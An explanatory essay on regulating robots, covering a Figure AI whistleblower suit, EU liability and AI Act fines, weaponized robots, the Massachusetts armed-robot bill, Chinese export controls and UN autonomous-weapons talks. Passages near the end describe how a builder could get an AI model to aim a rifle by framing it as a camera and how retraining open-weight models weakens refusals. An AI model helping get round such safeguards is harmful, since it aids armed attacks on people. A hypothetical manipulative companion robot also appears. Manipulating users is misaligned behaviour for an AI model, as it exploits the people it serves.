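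Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported.

The complaint alleges that impact tests on the F.02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). It also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. The gash was three-quarters of an inch deep according to Robotics and Automation News, but a quarter of an inch according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*.

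The most serious allegation for a regulator is Gruendel's claim that the company "gutted" his safety plan in the month that a large funding round closed. He says he had prepared the plan for a presentation to two prospective investors. If that is true, the investors funded a company that was less safe than the one presented to them.

Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove his claims in court. He says the company gave a vague change in business direction as the reason at the time. He asked for damages and a jury trial. No verdict or settlement appears to have followed, so these claims remain unproven. Even if accurate, the force measurements would not show that the robot was unsafe in use, because engineers can limit the speed of a strong arm when somebody is near.

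Engineer Devin Kim made a similar claim against Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in June 2026. He says a co-founder fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Neither case proves retaliation. But both men had lost their jobs months before they went to court, which could discourage other engineers from raising concerns, whoever wins.

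European law forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of product safety law, and the AI Act extends that protection to breaches of the Act. This may help an employee get her job back or obtain compensation. Authorities would detect more violations if they also paid a share of the fine to people whose evidence led to it, as some American agencies do. Rewards would also attract some false reports, which the authorities would have to spend time checking.

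### Who pays the injured person

An injured person usually wants compensation rather than a fine. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) requires the maker of a defective product to pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker was not careless. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into their own laws.

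The directive counts software as a product, whether it is in the robot or on a server, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A maker stays responsible for defects caused by its own later updates or by its failure to supply a security update the robot needed. So the companion robot's maker could not defend itself by saying that the robot was harmless when it left the factory. If an intruder exploits a defect to injure somebody, the intruder's share of the blame does not reduce the maker's liability. A repair shop that substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control can be liable as if it were the maker.

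The injured person still has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary.
- If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It does the same if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
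- If the case is so technical that she would have excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its effect, she need only show that it is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. If a care robot drops a patient and its maker refuses to hand over the black-box records, the court will presume a defect, and the maker will have to prove there was none. But a company only has to disclose evidence it has, so an unscrupulous one may prefer not to fit a recorder unless another law requires it. The patient could then argue that the missing records made her case excessively difficult to prove, and a court might agree.

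The directive does little for the woman with the overpriced alarm. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss such as her $180 a year. She would have a case if the robot persuaded her not to call a doctor and she became seriously ill, and perhaps if a psychiatrist diagnosed an illness caused by her dependence on the robot. To recover the money, she would have to use consumer law, which lets customers end a contract or get a price reduction after an unfair sales practice. She probably wouldn't sue over $180, but a consumer organisation could sue on behalf of thousands of customers.

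### Fines and prison sentences

Under the AI Act, a company that uses a prohibited practice, such as harmful manipulation, can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

The maximum fine for giving misleading information to the authorities is much lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which makes lying attractive to a guilty company. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion expects a €70 million fine if it tells the truth. If it lies and the authority finds out, it risks another €10 million, for a total of €80 million. Lying therefore has a lower expected cost unless the authority has at least an 87.5% chance of discovering the truth (70 ÷ 80). American prosecutors could treat Volkswagen's concealment much more severely, because obstruction was a separate crime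 and an employee could go to prison for destroying documents.

The AI Act sets fines rather than prison sentences, so a manager's criminal liability depends on national law. Managers are generally most at risk if they knowingly deceive customers or officials, as at Volkswagen, if they destroy evidence, or if their negligence kills or injures somebody. A hidden sales program could amount to fraud if the robot gave false information about the alarm. A robot's sad face would be hard to prosecute because it is not clearly a false statement.

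South Korea's law on serious accidents goes further, exposing responsible executives to at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about €600,000) after a workplace death. ZDNet Korea reports that Park Ji-hoon, an adviser at a Korean law firm, expects the law to apply to humanoid robots. He says that even if the robot's AI made the fatal decision, investigators will start from the death and ask whether executives had failed to remove a foreseeable danger. They will then check the company's earlier risk assessment against the legal standard. Korea has no settled safety standard for humanoids, so executives could find it hard to know in advance which precautions would be enough. The threat of prison may make them careful, but it may also lead them to keep useful robots out of their factories.

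### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if breaking it would cost more, on average, than it brings in. Let *G* be the gain from breaking the rule, *F* the penalty and *p* the probability that the company has to pay it. The penalty deters if

p × F > G

Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion can gain €50 million by manipulating its customers. Its maximum fine under the AI Act is 7% of turnover, or €70 million. The fine deters only if *p*, the probability of being fined, is greater than 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%.

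That condition is hard to meet, because *p* is the chance that the authority both notices the breach and proves it, including significant harm. If it has a 50% chance of noticing and then a 50% chance of proving its case, *p* is 25%, and a €70 million fine deters only breaches that would gain less than €17.5 million.

Other costs lower the required probability. The figures in the table apply if the gain stays at €50 million and the company pays every item in full.

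| What the company pays if caught | Total | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum fine | €35 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| Maximum fine | €70 million | 71% |
| Maximum fine and a €30 million recall | €100 million | 50% |
| Maximum fine, recall and €50 million in damages | €150 million | 33% |

These costs can't always simply be added together. A recall is expensive if the company has to collect its robots and refund the buyers, but it can remove a sales program from its server in an afternoon for almost nothing. Damages may also reduce the fine, as when American prosecutors subtracted $11 billion from Volkswagen's.

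Better detection can have as large an effect. If the authorities have a 10% chance of catching and penalising the company each year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The maximum fine alone would cost the company €29 million on average, which is too little, but the full €150 million would cost it €61 million. If the authorities raise the yearly chance to 30%, perhaps by rewarding whistleblowers and buying robots under false names, the five-year chance rises to 83%. The fine alone would then cost the company €58 million on average, which is just enough. Catching the company sooner would also reduce its gain.

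The European maximum is also weak because it depends on one year's turnover, while the gain can build up over many. If the same company gained €50 million every year for five years, it would be €180 million ahead even after paying the maximum fine. American law is better here because it allows a criminal fine of twice the gain or twice the loss. A fine of twice the gain deters whenever *p* is above 50%, however long the cheating lasted. To deter a company with only a 20% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be more than five times the gain.

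All these calculations assume that the company can pay. If its assets are worth *A*, it can't lose more than that, so the condition becomes

p × (the smaller of F and A) > G

A toy company with a turnover of €5 million might gain €1 million from a manipulative bear. Because the company is small, its maximum fine would be only €350,000, which would not deter it even if detection were certain. Raising the maximum to €10 million would make little difference if the company had only €200,000 in the bank. Its owners could take the profits out each year, close the company when the inspectors came and start another one.

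Lawmakers can make companies other than the manufacturer liable. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person can claim from the importer if the manufacturer is outside the European Union, and in some cases from the warehouse company, the shop or the online marketplace. A large importer has more to lose than a toy start-up, so it may inspect the bears more carefully. But the directive would give it no reason to worry about subscriptions that merely cost too much.

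A regulator could also make small companies deposit money before they sell anything. If the toy company sold 10,000 bears and had a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed €2 million, or €200 a bear. That would be a minor expense on a humanoid robot that costs as much as a car, but it is about twice the price of a $99 bear. Honest start-ups would have to raise the deposit too.

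## Armed robots and builders who ignore the rules

A deposit restrains only companies that intend to sell their robots openly. A man who buys a used robot dog and bolts a rifle to it has no product to certify, no turnover to fine and no customers to compensate. The European Union's Machinery Regulation exempts private owners like him. It also exempts weapons and machines for soldiers or the police, so it doesn't cover companies that arm robots for governments. The remaining ways to restrain these builders are promises by robot makers, criminal law, export licences, refusals by suppliers, and treaties.

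### The makers' pledge

During 2022, people posted videos of powerful guns strapped to commercial legged robots, and some of the videos explained how to attach the guns. Six robotics companies, including the makers of some of these robots, responded in October with an open letter, which *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprinted in full. The companies were Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics.

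The companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others who did. They said they would review what customers planned to do with a robot "when possible", and would explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They also asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse, because they did not think their own commitment was enough.

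Nobody checks whether the six keep these promises, and the letter sets no penalty for breaking them. The signatories also said they were not objecting to "existing technologies that nations and their government agencies use to defend themselves". Strictly interpreted, this exception covers missiles and armed drones that armies already had in 2022, but not a new gun for a robot dog. However, a company that wanted to sell to an army could interpret it more broadly.

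The promise to review customers' plans covers only the first buyer. The man in the garage bought his robot from a stranger, who may have bought it from a university. A technical feature might stop him, such as one that makes the robot stop walking when it detects a recoil or an unfamiliar load on its back. But a missed step or a heavy camera could also trigger that feature, and he could replace the robot's software.

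One signatory, Open Robotics, maintains ROS, a widely used set of free software for building robots, and Gazebo, a program for simulating them. In its *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the organisation admitted that its permissive licences make it difficult, "if not impossible", to keep people from using its software in weapons. It could withhold only its own expertise and labour.

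People continued to arm robots after the letter. In May 2024 the Chinese army took a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back to a joint exercise in Cambodia, where state television filmed it. The robot resembled a Unitree model. Unitree said that it did not sell to the military, which could be true even if it made the robot, since the army could have bought it from a dealer. In the United States, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, people have been selling robots with flamethrowers and mounting machine guns on robot dogs.

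Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, told Axios in 2022 that he was worried about "makeshift efforts" to arm commercial robots and wanted a policy that "prohibits bad actors from misusing" them. Boston Dynamics then helped write such a policy.

### The Massachusetts bill

Boston Dynamics, which is based in Massachusetts, worked with state legislators Lindsay Sabadosa and Michael Moore and the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, on a bill to ban armed robots. The first version, from 2023, set fines of $5,000 to $25,000. The version Sabadosa filed in January 2025, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), or H.1978, replaced the fines with prison sentences. Moore filed a companion bill, S.1208, in the Senate. Wessling (2025) reported in *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*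 that Boston Dynamics and two robotics organisations testified for the legislation in July 2025.

The legislature's joint judiciary committee combined Sabadosa's bill with another, and the House's budget committee then rewrote the result. The final text, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026, H.5444), makes it a crime to knowingly manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot with a weapon mounted on it. It defines a robot as any device that can move or fly and that works at a distance from its operator, whether it follows commands or responds to its sensors. This definition covers drones, and probably a rifle on a motorised stand.

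A first offence would carry 18 months to five years in prison, with no parole in the first 18 months. A second offence would carry five to seven years, a third seven to ten, and a fourth ten to fifteen. Anyone harmed by a violation could also sue for damages and, if they won, recover their lawyers' fees.

A fine can't take more money than a builder has. The man in the garage may own nothing worth taking, but he can still go to prison for 18 months. The prison sentence deters him only if he thinks the police might find the robot, and it will hardly worry somebody who already plans to kill people with it.

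Michael Day, who introduced the bill on the House floor, gave two examples of such people, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. In 2024, police arrested a Tennessee man who was preparing to attack an electricity substation with a bomb on a drone. An Arizona teenager went to prison for planning to set off an explosive attached to a drone at a pride parade in Phoenix. Other laws were enough to catch both, so the bill would probably have added little to their punishment. It would help more when police find an armed drone and can't prove what its owner meant to do with it, because possession alone would be a crime.

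The bill defines a weapon as a device designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or injure a person. A kitchen knife doesn't meet that definition, so a robot carrying one would be legal until somebody used it to threaten someone. The 2025 version listed flamethrowers as an example of a weapon, but the 2026 version doesn't, so a company that sells a flamethrowing robot could more easily argue that it designed the machine to burn weeds. Somebody who sold only the bracket that holds a rifle on a robot's back would escape the main ban unless prosecutors could show that the seller was helping a particular buyer break it.

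A separate clause forbids anyone to knowingly use a robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass somebody or physically restrain them. The penalty for a first offence is up to two and a half years in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. This might deter an abusive man from having a robot follow his partner around their home. But the restraint rule has no exception for care. A nursing home could break it by using a robot to hold back a confused man who was about to walk into the road, although most people would want the robot to do so. No clause would cover the companion robot's sales pitch.

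The ban on weapons exempts the US Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard, and defence companies working under a contract with the department or a waiver from the state's attorney general. The attorney general could also grant waivers for education, entertainment and testing technology that prevents people from arming robots. A start-up that wanted to build an armed robot before offering it to the army would need a waiver, as would a company building one for a foreign army.

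The police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when somebody's life is in imminent danger. For example, they could blow open a door to reach a hostage, but the exemption wouldn't cover shooting the hostage-taker. Such rules are politically difficult. Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously approved a bill on armed robots in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Mintz explains that Newsom thought it restricted the police too much.

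The House also weakened one of the limits on the police. The 2025 version would have required a warrant before police sent any robot onto private property if an officer would need one in the same situation. The 2026 text requires a warrant only for a robot that carries a weapon or "disrupter technology", a term it does not define. The wording doesn't apply to an unarmed drone with a camera, although the Daily Hampshire Gazette described the bill as restricting drone surveillance in general.

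The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the Senate's budget committee the next day. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) lists no later action. The legislature's formal session ended on 31 July. NEPM's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026) explains that new rules let lawmakers continue working on bills that had passed both chambers and were in negotiation by then. This bill did not qualify because only the House had passed it.

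The bill could still pass in an informal session before the end of the year, although a single member's objection can stop a bill there. Supporters of a stalled bill on wheelchair repairs were also hoping for passage in an informal session, according to NEPM's *Wheelchair repair bill stalls as legislature ends formal session* (2026). Before the formal session ended, Mintz had also suggested putting the ban into a large economic development bill, which was still in negotiation after the deadline. If neither route works, the sponsors will have to start again, as they did when the previous session's version lapsed on 31 December 2024.

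Even if the bill passes, it will apply only in Massachusetts. Someone who armed a robot in neighboring New Hampshire would not break that law unless they brought the robot into Massachusetts.

### China's export licences

China makes most of the world's legged robots, so its government can restrict who gets them in a way that Massachusetts cannot. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence for legged robots that meet any one of seven criteria. The announcement, reprinted in full in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026), sets separate limits for robots with feet and robots with wheeled legs.

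| Criterion | Robots with feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with batteries, under rated load | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| or weight without batteries | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works stably at | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below |
| Communication | Radio or satellite | Radio or satellite |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
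| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

The two weights count as one criterion. The word "radio" could be read to include Wi-Fi, which is a kind of radio. If Wi-Fi counted, almost every robot dog on sale would need a licence and the other six criteria would be pointless. The Chinese text uses a word that usually means a radio set or a radio station, so officials probably mean the sort of equipment soldiers carry.

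The controls also cover motorised joints designed for these robots if their maximum torque (turning force) exceeds both 200 newton-metres and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of the joint's weight. A joint that delivers 210 newton-metres and weighs 2.0 kg reaches 105 per kilogram, so it needs a licence. If the maker adds a thicker case that raises the weight to 2.2 kg, the figure falls to about 95 and the joint no longer needs a licence, although it is just as strong.

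#### A robot just under the limits

Suppose a Chinese company designs a four-legged robot that weighs 79 kg with its batteries and 64 kg without. It runs at 19 km/h, travels 14 km on a charge, jumps 59 cm and climbs a 29 cm ledge. It works from −29°C to 54°C and communicates only by Wi-Fi. The wording leaves it unclear whether this robot needs a licence. It doesn't if the rated load means only the conditions under which the company weighs the robot, but it does if the weight includes cargo, because 1 kg of cargo would bring the total to 80 kg.

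When a product's specifications are close to the export-control limits, as this robot's are, the company must state on the customs form that the product is not controlled and give its actual figures. Customs officers who doubt those figures can hold the shipment while they investigate, and an officer could check most of them in an afternoon with a stopwatch and scales.

Once the robot is abroad, its buyer can modify it to exceed the limits. Its batteries weigh 15 kg, so a pack with 10% more capacity adds about 1.5 kg. This brings the robot to 80.5 kg and lets it travel a little over 15 km, even with the extra weight. It now exceeds two of the limits, though nobody exported a controlled robot. If the company had used software to limit the speed to 19 km/h, the buyer might also find a way to remove that restriction.

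He may not need to bother, because none of the criteria measures how well a robot carries or aims a weapon. An ordinary stair is less than 20 cm high, so a robot that can't climb a 30 cm step could still go upstairs with a rifle on its back. Rui Ma, an expert on Chinese technology, told AP that many of Unitree's four-legged robots are small, light research models that the controls are unlikely to affect. Those are also the easiest robots for a private buyer to afford. The controls make more sense against a foreign army, which would want heavy robots that can cross 15 km of desert.

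The licences also do not affect buyers inside China, including its army, or robots made elsewhere. An analyst told AP that some Chinese manufacturers may move production abroad to avoid the licences.

#### Two-legged robots and software

Robots with one or two legs need no export licence unless they can be assembled into a robot that needs one. A company could therefore export a 90 kg humanoid that runs at 20 km/h from China without a licence. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, didn't make this clear and described the measures as controls on advanced humanoids. Shares in Unitree and UBTECH fell after the announcement, although UBTECH said the rules had no direct effect on its business.

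AP attributed the exemption to humanoids' limited military use, and people in the industry consider four-legged robots steadier outdoors. But Song Zhongping, a Chinese military expert, said that people could modify humanoids into lethal weapons, according to Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026). Reuters had reported in September that China's defence industry was speeding up research into military uses for humanoids, according to *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

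Software and know-how face wider controls than the robots themselves. Global Times lists four kinds of software that will need a licence if a company designed it specifically for legged robots of any type:

- operating systems
- simulators
- platforms that link robots to remote computers
- systems for collecting data and training models

The list also covers ten kinds of technology, including dexterous hands, task decision-making, human–machine interaction and the control of robot swarms. The government exempts technology for controlling a robot's movements if the purpose is basic research.

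Since humanoids are legged robots, a company could ship a humanoid abroad without a licence but need a licence to send the system that trained it. It's unclear from the announcement how officials will treat the operating system already installed in an exempt robot. If the installed system needed its own licence, the exemption would be of very little use.

These controls may keep a foreign rival from copying a Chinese factory's methods, but they will do less to stop someone who wants to arm a single robot. That person can download ROS, which people use on robots with wheels, arms or propellers as well as legs, so it would be hard to classify as software designed specifically for legged robots.

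#### Non-proliferation or leverage

The commerce ministry says one reason for the controls is to prevent the spread of weapons. It points out that these robots can scout for troops and dispose of bombs, and promises to approve applications that meet the rules. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy for international trade in Beijing, told Global Times that some legged robots could end up in regional wars and that the controls could reduce that risk.

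Many foreign analysts see the move as a trade weapon. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University told Bloomberg that China was "systematically identifying and controlling technologies" in which its companies play a key role. Bloomberg called the move tit-for-tat because the US communications regulator had effectively blocked imports of new models of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China is trying to keep selling ordinary robots while retaining control of the best ones and the important parts and software.

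The two readings fit different parts of the list. Range, heat resistance and satellite links matter to soldiers, so those criteria are what one would expect from a government worried about weapons. Human–machine interaction and robot arm design matter at least as much to a foreign company that wants to compete with Unitree as to soldiers. The exemption for humanoids suits Chinese exporters, who shipped 97% of the world's humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Bloomberg. A licence lets officials pursue both aims, since they can refuse both armies and competitors. If anyone publishes the applications they refuse, it will become clearer which aim matters more.

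The American import ban may affect the man in the garage more than the Chinese licences do. The ban covers small robots as well as large ones, although regulators adopted it because they feared weaknesses in the supply chain. But it blocks only new models, so he can still buy an older one.

### Suppliers who cut off a customer

Some builders rent the software that turns their instructions into a robot's movements, and the company that provides it can refuse to serve them. In January 2025, OpenAI cut off a developer who had connected one of its models to a robotic rifle. The model turned his spoken, ordinary-language instructions into commands for the motors that aimed and fired the rifle. OpenAI's policies forbade customers from using its services to develop or use weapons.

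A supplier can act much faster than a court. OpenAI cut off the developer's access to its model at once, without having to prove a crime or show that anyone was in danger. It cut off FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, within a day of PIRG's report too. A supplier in California can also close an account in any country.

But the supplier has to find out what the customer is doing, and this customer had posted videos of his rifle. A more discreet builder could tell the model that it was controlling a camera on a tripod. "Turn 10 degrees left and press the button" is the same request whether the button takes a photograph or fires a bullet. OpenAI would see only the text, unless the builder also sent pictures from the rifle's camera.

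Losing the account also deprived the developer of only one part of his machine. He still had the rifle, the motors and the program that connected them, and could replace the missing model with another company's. Or he could use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. It runs on the builder's own computer, so no supplier can see his requests or close his account. Its maker may have trained it to refuse to help with weapons, but retraining can weaken that tendency, and a request about a tripod would contain nothing for it to refuse.

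Publishers of open-weight models sometimes attach a licence that forbids military use or violence. They can sue a builder who breaks it, if they learn who the builder is. But they can withhold little from that builder, because they have already made the model available to everyone. Open Robotics had the same problem with ROS.

Turning a short spoken order into an angle and a trigger signal takes much less ability than writing a program or holding a long conversation, so a builder doesn't need one of the most advanced models, which few companies have. The builder could even use a joystick instead of a language model. The supplier's refusal is more useful against a robot that has to understand a strange building, tell one person from another and plan its own route, as long as no free model can do those things equally well.

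Sellers of guns and ammunition may have a better chance than sellers of software of stopping someone from building an armed robot. A robot dog without a rifle is as harmless as when it was sold, and many countries already require a licence to buy a rifle. This check is also weak in countries where guns are easy to buy.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments are the largest potential buyers of armed robots, but the pledge, the Massachusetts bill and the Machinery Regulation don't restrict them. International humanitarian law does, and it already applies to robots. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Diplomats have been discussing for more than ten years whether autonomous weapons need their own treaty.

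An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone activates it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches it on may not know whom, when or where it will strike. Ronald Arkin proposed his ethical governor to make such machines obey the laws of war, but the International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that armies can predict and limit the effects of these weapons well enough to comply with the law. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

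The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

They held their seventh review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Beforehand, a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of a set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The Ukrainian site LB.ua reported that Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which both sides use drones heavily, supported or was at least willing to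 accept a protocol.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also caused several formal meetings to be cancelled during the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). In a 2022 paper for the talks, China had proposed banning only autonomous weapons that combine several extreme features. One was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so a manufacturer could presumably avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

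The delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November. The experts have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN's secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations.

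After a decade of only discussing the subject, the delegates agreed to draw up an instrument. But the states that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028, and nothing in the compromise makes that harder.

The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officers think governments should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where no single state would have a veto. Governments negotiated a landmine treaty this way in the 1990s. Most states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China never did. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the main producers refused to sign would not limit the largest arsenals, but it might make the weapons harder to sell and embarrass allies who wanted to buy them.

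Even a treaty that everybody signed would not cover many armed robots. If the man in the garage steers his robot dog by remote control and pulls the trigger himself, the weapon isn't autonomous. The talking rifle probably wasn't autonomous either, if its owner told it where to aim and when to fire. If the owner instead programmed it to shoot anyone who came through the gate, it would select its own targets and fit the definition.

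A treaty would bind an individual builder only if his government turned it into criminal law. The UN human rights office has warned that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get. A treaty could reduce that risk if it made states secure their stocks and refuse exports. It would do little about a weapon built at home from a commercial robot, a legally bought rifle and a free AI model.
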